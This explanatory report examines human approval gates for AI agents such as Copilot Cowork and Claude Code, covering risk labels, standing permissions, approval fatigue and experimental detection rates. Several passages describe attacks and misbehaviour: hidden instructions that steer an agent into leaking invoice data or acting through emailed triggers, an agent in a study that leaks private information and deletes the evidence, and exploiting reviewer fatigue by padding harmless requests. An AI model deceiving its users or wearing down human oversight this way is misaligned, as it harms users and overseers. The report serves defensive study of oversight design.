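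On 1 September 2026, Microsoft announced an approval feature for Copilot Studio. The person who builds an agent can require approval for any of its tools, and can set this separately for each agent. When the agent calls one of those tools, the user sees a request in Teams or Copilot describing what the agent intends to do. She can approve it once, approve it for the session or deny it, but she cannot edit it. Microsoft listed the feature as in development, with release due in September.

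A company that builds an agent in Copilot Studio could therefore require approval for every email, whereas Heil found no setting that lets an administrator force Cowork to ask for approval. The approver can also be someone other than the user. A preview feature for Copilot Studio agents that operate a computer's screen directly lets the builder name a person for the agent to contact when it needs confirmation or more information. That person may know the company's rules better than the user does, but would be less likely to know which Anna the user meant.

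## Risk indicators on medium- and high-risk actions

Some of Cowork's approval dialogs carry a label that marks the action as medium or high risk. According to Microsoft's user manual, the label is there "so you can gauge the impact before deciding".

None of Microsoft's main documents on Cowork gives criteria for medium and high risk. The page of common questions repeats the manual's explanation, the application card mentions the indicator without defining it, and the August support page leaves it out. These documents therefore don't show whether an email to a customer is medium or high risk, or whether all emails get the same level. A dialog with no label could mean that the action is low risk or that its risk was never assessed.

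The word "impact" suggests that the risk level describes how much damage an action could do. A user could easily think it describes how likely the agent is to have made a mistake instead, since people often call something risky when they expect it to go wrong.

### What a risk level combines

An email's risk depends on at least four things, which a single label reduces to one rating: the chance that the email contains a mistake, the damage the mistake would do, whether the sender could undo it, and how many people the email reaches.

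*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) includes a rubric that grades the likelihood and severity of an agent action's outcomes separately. But the score runs only from 0 (worst) to 3, and a possible severe outcome gets the same 1 as a likely mild one, though the two call for different responses. Suppose one email has a 1% chance of costing the account manager's company €50,000 and another has a 50% chance of costing it €1,000. The expected loss is €500 in both cases. She should proofread the second email, because she has a good chance of finding something to fix. She will probably find nothing in the first, so it may be wiser to ask a colleague to look at it too.

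The same kind of harm can also vary in severity. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a severity scale for agents' actions, gives the example of a privacy breach, which can be a draft the user can still delete or an irreversible disclosure to outsiders. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that they care whether they can undo an action and whether it matches what they wanted.

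The number of recipients affects both the damage from a mistaken email and the chance of repairing it. The account manager can phone one customer to correct a wrong figure. After an email to 400 customers, she can only send a correction, which some of them may not read.

### Labels fixed by type of action

The simplest way to set a risk level is to look it up by type of action. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a fixed table to grade the requests that its benchmark plants in agents' tasks. The lowest tier covers reversible changes that stay with the user, such as a note or a draft. The middle tier covers actions that send something to someone else, such as a message, or that delete something. The top tier covers payments, purchases and sending passwords or codes.

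A lookup is cheap and predictable, but this one puts almost every email in the middle tier. A company might refine it by treating external email as high risk and internal email as medium risk. Here is that invented rule applied to two pairs of emails:

| Email | Label | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| To a customer, confirming the time of a call | High | Someone joins at the wrong time |
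| To a customer, accepting the price in a draft contract | High | The company loses money or ends up in a dispute |
| To a colleague, with the canteen menu | Medium | Almost nothing |
| To all staff, with a spreadsheet of salaries attached | Medium | Hundreds of people see private information |

The rule gives the routine customer email the same label as the contractual one. It also rates the time of a call as riskier than the salary spreadsheet, so a user who followed the labels would focus on the wrong actions.

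Hospital prescribing software, which warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, has a similar weakness. According to *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, the companies that supply the severity ratings lack ready access to the patient's clinical details, so they rate each combination for a generic situation.

A risk label based on the type of action is also a poor guide to how likely the agent is to be wrong. In one group of scenarios in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, agents followed a planted request in 45.9% of runs when the action was reversible and in 44.8% when it moved money or credentials.

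### Labels computed for each action

A computed label can take account of the recipients, the attachments and the user's instructions. Fixed rules can handle simple checks such as counting recipients, but recognising that an email accepts a contract probably needs a language model.

Some harmful emails look innocent even on close inspection. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv, which the agent then asks to email to the auditor. The user has allowed email, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is ordinary. To see the problem, someone has to compare the file's contents with the original instruction.

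Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps its own record of which files the agent used to make each new file, and compares each proposed action with the user's instruction. In a test, it flagged 107 of 120 forbidden actions and five of 120 permitted ones. Without the comparison, it caught 30 rather than 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, and false alerts rose from five to 15. Generic warnings about sensitive actions were a poor substitute for checking the user's instruction. But the monitor had a complete record of the agent's work, which may be hard to obtain when an agent uses other companies' software.

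Letting the agent rate the risk of its own actions would be a mistake. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that language models tend to rate an action as less risky when the conversation presents it as their own.

### Amazon's three tiers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has published a fuller scheme than Microsoft's. Its guidance page for organisations that build agents, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts actions by impact and reversibility. The office examples below are invented.

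| Tier | Which actions | What happens | Office example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low risk and reversible | The agent goes ahead | Saving a report in the user's own folder |
| Notify | Medium risk | The agent goes ahead, and the operator knows about it | Moving an internal meeting |
| Approve | High risk or irreversible | The agent waits for a person's explicit approval | Sending a contract to a customer |

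The organisation that builds the agent assigns the risk tiers. AWS advises it to write them as rules in Cedar, a language for access policies, so that a gateway enforces them before the agent can act. An automatic filter first removes content that breaks the organisation's policies, which leaves the ambiguous cases for human reviewers. Each reviewer should receive a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the steps taken so far. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system uses a safe default. The system logs who made each decision, when and why.

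Cowork shows a labelled dialog and waits before taking a medium-risk action, while Amazon's scheme lets such an action go ahead. Amazon's top tier, which requires approval, also includes irreversible actions that are harmless. Taken strictly, this puts a two-line thank-you note to a customer in the same tier as a contract, since the sender can't recall either.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a companion page on security, sets different approval requirements. Its baseline lets an agent read data freely but requires one reviewer even for low-risk changes, and stricter approval for financial transactions, data deletion and external communications. Saving a report would therefore need one reviewer under this page but no approval under the first.

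On the security page, AWS recommends combining fixed properties, such as the action's type and target, with signals from the request, such as its frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies. These signals would probably not flag a message to the wrong Anna, because the account manager writes to customers all day. AWS also warns against relying on a language model to rate risk if it reads the same untrusted content as the request, which an attacker could use to get a dangerous request marked as low risk. Fixed rules should determine the final risk level, with a model's rating as an optional input.

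### Why most marked actions are fine

Serious mistakes are rare, so even a fairly accurate label will mostly mark actions that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are seriously wrong, and a label marks 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the rest. These are invented numbers:

| | Wrong | Fine | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 16 | 98 | 114 | 14% |
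| Not marked | 4 | 882 | 886 | 0.5% |
| All actions | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |

A marked action is about 30 times as likely to be wrong as an unmarked one, so the label is informative. But the user, who doesn't see this table, checks marked actions one at a time, and 86% of them are fine. There is a 47% chance that the first five she checks are all fine, and after that she may decide that the label means nothing.

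The share of marked actions that are wrong depends heavily on how many harmless actions the label marks. If it marked only 1% of them, 62% of marked actions would be wrong. If it marked half of them, as a label on every external email might, the figure would be 3%. With the alert rates that Hossain and colleagues measured for their monitor, it would be about 30%. The share also falls as the agent improves, which makes the label look worse. If only five of the 1,000 actions were wrong, and the label still marked 80% of the wrong actions and 10% of the harmless ones, just 4% of marked actions would be wrong.

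This calculation treats the label as a way of finding mistakes. Cowork's label may instead mark actions that would do serious damage if they were wrong, in which case it could be correct on all 114, including the 98 that are fine. A user who takes "high risk" to mean "probably wrong" would still see those 98 as false alarms. Microsoft could reduce the confusion by giving a reason next to the risk level, such as "goes to 40 people outside your company".

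Drug alerts show the same pattern in practice. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe. Most of those overrides seem reasonable, because pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases.

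Labels still help a reviewer choose which actions to check when there isn't time to check them all. If the account manager has time to check 114 of the 1,000 actions and picks them at random, she can expect to see about two of the 20 wrong ones. If she checks the 114 marked actions instead, she will see 16.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians respond to severity levels. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared drug alerts with and without them. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts when the alerts had levels and 34% when they did not. The data came from only two hospitals, which may have differed in other ways, such as how easily a doctor could dismiss an alert.

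The user saves time by reading unmarked actions less carefully, but four of the 886 unmarked actions in the example are seriously wrong. She may also assume that an unlabeled email has passed a check, when the software may only have looked up its type. Hossain and colleagues address part of this problem with a monitor that returns "unknown" when evidence is missing, instead of treating the action as allowed. An approval dialog could similarly show "not assessed".

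### Habituation to security warnings

People respond less to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Much of the evidence comes from research on computer security warnings, which tested people using ordinary software rather than agents.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, published by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues in 2018, describes a three-week experiment with 102 students at a US university. Each weekday, the students had to install three apps on their own Android phones and rank them. The apps came from a store that the researchers had built but described to the students as independent. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. The students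 had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting.

The students saw 7,248 warnings, or just under five per person each weekday, and 2,695 of them listed a forbidden permission. Among the 55 students whose warning always looked the same, the refusal rate for the forbidden apps fell from 87% at the start to 55% after three weeks. Among the other 47, whose warning kept changing its appearance, sometimes with an animation, the rate fell from 87% to 76%. In a survey at the end, students rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, which suggests that they still cared about the rules but were reading the warnings less carefully. A break of a day or more partly restored their attention.

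Habituation can begin much sooner. Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* quotes the abstract of a brain-imaging study that found a large drop in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, in which people saw a dialog many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. An approval dialog has the same weakness if only the recipient changes from one email to the next.

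The app-store experiment may understate the problem for office agents. More than a third of its warnings listed a forbidden permission, so the students often had reason to keep reading. In the example above, only one in seven marked actions is wrong. But the account manager has more to lose from a bad email to her customer than a student has from a bad app in an experiment.

The varying design is also difficult to use for a risk label, because a colour or symbol has to mean the same thing each time. Software could instead vary the layout around the label, or reserve "high" for so few actions that users don't get used to seeing it.

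### Warnings in agent interfaces

Two experiments from 2026 tested how people respond to warnings and explanations about agents, though neither used medium and high levels like Cowork's.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks with an agent set up to deceive them. In the email task, the agent sent private information in a reply and then deleted the evidence. Participants saw a notice at the start, a reminder beside every response, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. Afterwards, 8.6% of those shown the notice said they had noticed something unusual or were unsure, compared with 20% for the reminder and 25% for the alert. These percentages are approximate because the paper gives two sets of group sizes.

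The alert is the closest of the three to a computed high-risk label, and about three quarters of the people who got it noticed nothing. It helped most when checking was easy. In a web-search task, 50% of people with the alert noticed a problem, compared with 9.8% of those with the notice, but in the email task the rate rose only from 9.3% to 15%. As a side effect of reminders and alerts, people who missed the attack often said they trusted the agent more afterwards, and some described the warnings as a sign of good safeguards.

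Hossain and colleagues tested what happens when the dialog gives people more to judge by. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of them harmful, using one of four dialogs:

| What the dialog showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
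| The user's instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last dialog stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. It did not label the action as dangerous. A reviewer could check the statement against the underlying records, but she could not check a risk label of "high" that way.

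Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further effect of organising it was uncertain, plausibly anywhere from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to four points more. Reviewers took about twice as long with the last dialog as with the first. Half of the requests were harmful, far more than an office worker would normally see. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when harmful requests are rare.

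## Permission given in advance

A user who is tired of approving harmless actions can turn off some of the prompts. In Copilot Cowork, she opens the dropdown beside the Send button and selects "Don't ask again". This gives a standing permission, which is consent given once that lets later actions of the same kind run without a prompt. Microsoft states in its overview that users approve each action before it happens, but that is no longer true for her.

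When the account manager selects Send, she approves one email, whose recipients and text she can read in the preview. If she selects "Don't ask again", she also approves future emails of that kind, which Cowork will send without anyone seeing a preview. She can decide whether Cowork should send such emails, but she can't check their recipients or text because Cowork hasn't written them yet.

Permission given in advance works almost as well as reviewing each email if the later emails are reminders to the same five colleagues. It works much less well if the error is in the details of one email. If Cowork addresses a message to the wrong Anna, the error appears only in that message's recipient list, so a general decision about whether Cowork may email customers would not catch it.

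One good email is also weak evidence that the next 50 will be good. If the agent gets 2% of emails wrong (an invented figure) and its mistakes are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one of those 50 is wrong.

### How far each permission reaches

For emails, Teams posts and edits to Office files in its own apps, Microsoft offers standing permission only for the current conversation, according to Heil. For connectors, it also offers a permanent option.

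That option became more important in autumn 2026, when connectors that could previously only read data gained tools to create, update and delete it. Microsoft's *Turn Copilot insights into action with connector write capabilities* (2026), which announced the tools' general availability on 9 November, gives examples that include creating Jira work items from a meeting transcript and changing a project's status in Notion.

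The connector rows below follow KBY Technologies' *Copilot Federated Connectors Write and Delete Data*, a news report on Microsoft's documentation.

| User's choice | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Send, Post or Create | One action | After that action |
| Don't ask again (email, Teams, Office files) | "Similar" actions | With the conversation |
| Allow for conversation (connectors) | One tool | With the conversation |
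| Always allow (connectors) | One tool | When the user changes the setting or the publisher changes the tool |

The labels are easy to confuse. On its training page, Microsoft uses "Always allow" for the email option that lasts one conversation, but the same label is permanent for connectors. An employee who learned the term there could select it for a Jira tool and wrongly expect the prompts to return in her next conversation.

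A conversation has no fixed length either. A user can resume an old task from her list, and Microsoft's manual doesn't specify whether an earlier "Don't ask again" still applies when she does. She can check in a side panel that lists the actions she has approved this way.

How much a user permits by approving one tool depends on what the tool can do. For example, a single Jira tool might handle every kind of change to a work item. A user who selects "Always allow" after watching Copilot correct a spelling mistake would then also be allowing it to close items, reassign them or change their deadlines in any project she can edit.

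Connector tools can also change after the user has agreed to them. According to itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors*, Microsoft plans to have connectors fetch their list of tools from the publisher's server as they run, so new tools will appear soon after the publisher adds them. New and changed tools that can write will require approval, so they won't inherit an old permission. But the tools run on the publisher's server, so if the publisher changed what a tool does without changing its listing, Copilot would probably not detect the change or ask for approval again.

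### What counts as similar

Microsoft doesn't define "similar" in Cowork's manual. Suppose Cowork finds the right Anna this time, and the account manager selects "Don't ask again" as she sends the report to the freight firm. Later in the same conversation, Cowork prepares a second email. Whether it stops for approval depends on which rule the software applies, and at least three are plausible:

| Second email | If all emails are similar | If emails to the same company are similar | If emails to the same people are similar |
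|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder to the same three contacts | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
| The report to the freight firm's finance director | No prompt | No prompt | Prompt |
| The report to a different customer | No prompt | Prompt | Prompt |

The last email would show one customer's support cases to another. Under the broadest rule, Cowork would send it without an approval prompt. Connector permissions apply to a tool regardless of the details of each action, and Cowork may well treat its email tool the same way. Until Microsoft documents the rule, it is safest to assume that "Don't ask again" covers every email in the conversation.

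Even the narrowest rule in the table checks only who receives the email, so the agent could send the same three contacts a second message that promises a refund or has the wrong file attached.

On its August support page, Microsoft advises: "Do not skip approval prompts for actions you are not certain about". This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because a user who grants standing permission would have to be certain about actions she hasn't seen.

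### Work that starts without the user

In an unattended run, a schedule or an event starts the work and no user is watching. Cowork supports both scheduled and event-triggered runs. A scheduled prompt runs at a set time, such as every Friday afternoon. Microsoft's manual gave a limit of five scheduled prompts per user in June, and Heil reported a limit of 25 in November.

Copilot Cowork gained event-driven tasks in July 2026, according to *Copilot Cowork can now watch for you. Here is what that changes*, a blog post by the Microsoft partner Braintree. The user describes what to watch for, such as an email from a certain person or a mention of her name in Teams. Cowork then drafts the automation, and she confirms it before it runs. *(Co)work in Progress*, Microsoft's release blog for Cowork, gives the example of a customer who writes about renewing a contract (ilyagrebnov, 2026). Cowork summarises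 the thread, looks up the deal terms, compares the options in Excel and prepares a reply with a one-page brief.

By default, the reply stays a draft until the user approves it. *What is New in Copilot Cowork*, a Microsoft blog post, describes the same rule for tasks that send a message or change a record in another system. Heil found two ways to avoid the approval prompt. The user can authorise the action when she sets up the task, or the task can use a connector tool that she has set to "Always allow" and that Cowork has a saved sign-in for.

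A user might select "Always allow" while she watches Copilot update a ticket, thinking only of that update. She could easily overlook that a task running at night can then use the same permission when she isn't there.

Users have a good reason to authorise actions at setup, because a run that waits for approval is only partly automatic. Suppose an account manager schedules a report for a freight firm at five on Fridays and has gone home by then. If the email needs approval, it waits until Monday.

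A user can catch some faults by watching a scheduled prompt's first run. When she activates the prompt, Cowork offers to run it immediately so that she can follow it and approve its actions. Braintree recommends reviewing the first few runs by hand. But early runs can reveal only the faults that occur in them. In the account manager's original task, Cowork left out cases marked "escalated". If no cases are escalated in the first three weeks of the Friday report, its figures will be right each time, and she may then authorise Cowork to send it unattended. If five cases are escalated in the fourth week, the customer will receive a report that omits them.

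Event-driven tasks have a further weakness because anyone who can email the user may be able to start a run, and the agent then reads that person's message. If the message contains hidden instructions, the user's only chance to notice their effect may be the approval prompt, which an authorisation given at setup removes.

### Autopilot

In September 2026, Microsoft presented Autopilot, previously called Scout, an agent that goes further in this direction. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reported that it can monitor channels, follow up on conversations and return to a project days after the first instruction. Spataro, the Microsoft executive who presented it, said it keeps working while its user sleeps and doesn't need continuous supervision. Autopilot was then in a private preview, and Microsoft planned to admit more customers at the end of the month.

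The user gives Autopilot a name, a role and a goal, and sets its permissions and limits. In Microsoft's example, it runs a supplier evaluation. It draws up the timetable and work plan, prepares meetings, follows up with people who haven't answered and asks the parties for up-to-date information. Autopilot has its own identity, memory and workspace, while Cowork acts as the user.

An agent can work without continuous supervision and still stop for approval, as Cowork does when its user is away. Infobae's report doesn't specify which of Autopilot's actions wait for a person. But the supplier evaluation would be slow if every message to a supplier did, so the limits that the user sets at the start probably have to replace many of the approvals that Cowork would ask for. She would be agreeing to a role, which is broader than a kind of action. "Ask suppliers for current information" could cover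 requesting a price list or telling a supplier what a competitor has offered.

### What administrators can forbid

Administrators apparently cannot forbid standing permissions in Cowork. Heil looked for a setting that disables "Always allow" and found none in Microsoft's documentation as of November. KBY Technologies calls the confirmation card the strongest safeguard but objects that users control it, not administrators.

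Administrators can instead block a connector, limit it to certain employees, or block individual tools. For example, a company could keep the tool that creates tickets and block the one that deletes them. No single setting makes connectors read-only. Administrators can also revoke a connector's saved sign-in. Because each action runs with the employee's own rights in the outside system, restricting those rights also restricts Copilot.

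A cautious company might want to let Cowork delete a ticket only if an employee approves that particular deletion, and none of these measures quite allows that. This limitation matters more for email, because few companies could take away an account manager's right to write to customers.

Gomez (2026), in *Copilot Studio*, describes hooks, a Microsoft feature in preview from late September. A hook can run a fixed workflow before every tool call and block the call. A company could use one to reject any email to an address outside an approved list, even if the user had agreed to it. Hooks apply only to some Copilot Studio agents.

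Companies that use Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can likewise list actions that its automated reviewer must refuse even when an employee asks for them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### How often people use standing permissions

KBY Technologies expects people to select "Always allow" on most prompts within about a week, but this is a guess. Anthropic has real figures for Claude Code, an agent that often works by running shell commands, which are typed instructions that can start a program, move a file or delete a folder. Users can write an "allow rule" so that certain commands run without a prompt, choose "don't ask again" on a prompt, or switch to a mode that bypasses all prompts.

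By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% of these active users had bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command at least once. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Many of the rules were almost unlimited. Anthropic reports that 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing anything run through a programming language such as Python. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent, because a Python script can delete or upload files. It is unclear whether these percentages refer to all active users or only to those who had written a rule. Nearly half of active users had an almost unlimited rule in the first case, and about a quarter did in the second.

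Programmers probably have more reason to give permission in advance than office workers. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code prompts developers for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, while the account manager's whole task produces two to four dialogs. Claude Code also stores users' rules in settings files, whereas Cowork's permission for email lasts only for one conversation. The closest match in Cowork is setting a connector tool to "Always allow", which lasts beyond the conversation and can cover much more than the action that prompted it.

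### The case for narrow permissions

The best argument for standing permissions is that attention is limited. A user who doesn't have to approve 30 routine reminders may read the one unusual email properly. She may also lose little protection by skipping those approvals, since people miss a lot even when a prompt appears. In an experiment by Anthropic, paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

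Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes are in the actions she stops checking. In the earlier example, the user refused half of the wrong actions whose fault she could see. If she waives prompts for actions that contain 5% of those visible faults, she has to catch 53% of the rest to do as well as before. If they contain 20%, she has to catch 63%. If they contain half, she has to catch all of the rest, and if they contain more than half, she can't do as well as before, however careful she is.

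Permission given in advance should cover actions that rarely go wrong, and preferably ones where a mistake does little damage. Sending five named colleagues a reminder with fixed wording and no attachment, until the project ends in December, would be a good candidate, but a permission for "emails to customers" would be too broad.

There is less evidence for the other half of the argument, that people read the remaining prompts more carefully when routine ones are removed. In Vance and colleagues' app-store experiment, students became worse at refusing forbidden apps as the warnings accumulated, which suggests that fewer prompts could help. But the experiment didn't test whether removing routine prompts has this effect. Users might just get through the remaining prompts faster.

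Cowork's current options only partly fit the defence. "Don't ask again" expires, but it may cover every email in the conversation. "Always allow" is limited to one tool but has no end date. A user can get closer to a narrow permission by giving each conversation a single job. The account manager could select "Don't ask again" in a conversation used only for the project reminders, and have Cowork email the freight firm from another, where the prompt still appears.

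## Whether people read what they approve

An approval gate can stop a harmful action only if the user notices the fault and refuses. In the formula for how much harm gets through, the detection rate, *d*, is the share of visible faults that the user refuses. The worked example used an invented rate of 50%. Experiments have found rates from about 5% to about 76%, and the range is wide partly because they tested very different situations.

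### Fatigue, bias and reasonable trust

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes users who "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". The account manager might read her first ten emails word by word and only glance at the sixtieth.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output despite contrary evidence, and it can happen without a long run of prompts. Even on her first day with the agent, the account manager might see 14 unresolved cases in the spreadsheet and still accept the nine in Cowork's report. If she never opens the spreadsheet, her problem is complacency, because she has checked too little to find the contrary evidence.

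Both problems are older than AI agents. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about the operators of automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise the central irony: as a system does more, its operator loses skill and awareness, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. They argue that this also applies to people who supervise agents. An account manager who compiled the case reports herself would know that 14 cases were open. After a year of delegating the reports, she may have no number to compare with the nine.

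In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that attention plays a central part in both complacency and automation bias. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they normally do for someone who delegates work to do something else. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it.

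But approving something without checking it can also be reasonable. Suppose checking a report takes three minutes, and there is a 2% chance of a mistake that would take an hour to fix. Even if checking always finds the mistake, it saves only 1.2 minutes on average, so the user should skip it. If the mistake would take two working days to fix, checking saves about 19 minutes on average and is well worth doing. A user with reasonable trust checks more when a mistake would be more serious or the agent has a poor record, while a tired user may check less regardless of either.

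Reasonable trust and inattention can look the same from the outside. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* watched an agent more or less closely depending on the risk and their trust in it, but also on time and fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. That looks more like reasonable trust, since a user who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt.

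Asking people how carefully they check doesn't establish whether they read what they approve, either. In Li and colleagues' experiment, an agent deceived its users. Beforehand, 75.9% of participants said they often checked AI output, but few noticed the deception. Participants who were confident they could spot problems did no better than the others. One student described checking the first few items and trusting the rest if those matched.

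### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts deserve refusal. A perfect reviewer approves 99% of the prompts, and a user who never reads anything approves 100%. The approval rate also doesn't show whether a user refused the right ones:

| What the user refuses | Approval rate | Bad actions stopped, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 bad actions | 99% | 10 |
| The 10 bad actions and 20 harmless ones | 97% | 10 |
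| 30 actions at random | 97% | 0.3 on average |
| Nothing | 100% | 0 |

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In an August article, it gave a figure of 97%, which it takes as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may be right, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish it, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands that careful users would approve too.

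The rise from 93% to 97% also doesn't prove that fatigue got worse. Newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands, and some of the users who refused most often may have switched to Claude Code's automated reviewer, an AI model that allows or blocks commands in place of the user.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, 13 times the rate for individual prompts. Many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, because a plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, and rejecting it is a natural way to ask for a different approach. But users could hardly reject so many plans without reading them, so the low refusal rate for commands isn't due to a general unwillingness to disagree with the agent.

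People who read a plan may still miss its faults. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes an experiment in which 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for six everyday tasks. The agent's plans for three of the tasks were flawed. Among people who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan, depending on the task and the group.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

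To measure whether people notice bad actions, researchers have to know which actions are bad, so Anthropic planted one in a coding study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because the change affected only what the tester saw.

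Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. With a sample this large, chance alone would move that figure by only about two percentage points either way. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
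| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, so a person would have added very little as a second check in this experiment.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Randomly assigning the command's position would have ruled this out, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

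Attackers could also exploit fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause it. If the drop is real, an attacker who could make an agent request approval for 50 harmless actions before a harmful one would cut the chance of refusal by more than two thirds.

### What these rates do to the formula

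The planted commands were clearly dangerous and visible in the prompts, so the testers' refusal rate can be used for *d*. The other values are the same as in the invented example, where 20 of 1,000 actions are wrong and 14.4 of those reach a gate with their fault visible.

| Detection rate | Wrong actions the gate stops | Wrong actions that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, the invented value | 7.2 | 12.8 |
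| 13.6%, all testers | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| 5%, after 50 or more prompts | 0.7 | 19.3 |

At 13.6%, the gate helps about as much as cutting the agent's error rate by 10%. At 5%, it stops fewer than one wrong action per 1,000 actions.

Better gates and previews can't make up for a user's inattention. Even if all 20 wrong actions reached a gate and every fault were visible, a user with a 13.6% detection rate would stop only 2.7 of them. Extra gates seemed to be a small improvement in the earlier example, and they help even less when the user is less attentive.

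### How far the result applies to email

Commands are harder to read than emails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear what it would do to the files. For example, a short command that starts a Python script looks routine but can run any code in the script. Emails are in ordinary language, and the account manager knows the customer, so she would probably reject more than 13.6% of emails with equally obvious faults.

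Many email faults are much less obvious, though, which would lower the rate. The wrong Anna looks like any other recipient, and the wrong figure is in an attachment.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but when a command with a familiar name ran a malicious script, they approved it 64.7% of the time. The script's contents were in the agent's log, just above the prompt. If people overlook evidence displayed that close to the prompt, they may well overlook the second page of an attachment.

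The players caught about two thirds of all threats, far more than Anthropic's testers did. About 34% of the game's commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. The testers may therefore have missed threats more because they weren't paying attention than because they didn't know what a threat looked like, although the two groups saw different commands. The players' vigilance also led them to block a harmless command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time.

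Anthropic's testers had nothing of their own to lose. An account manager who could lose a customer has more reason to read carefully, so her detection rate could be higher. Some testers may also have recognised the danger but approved the command because they were in a test environment, and those approvals would have counted as misses. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, which would make the measured rate too high.

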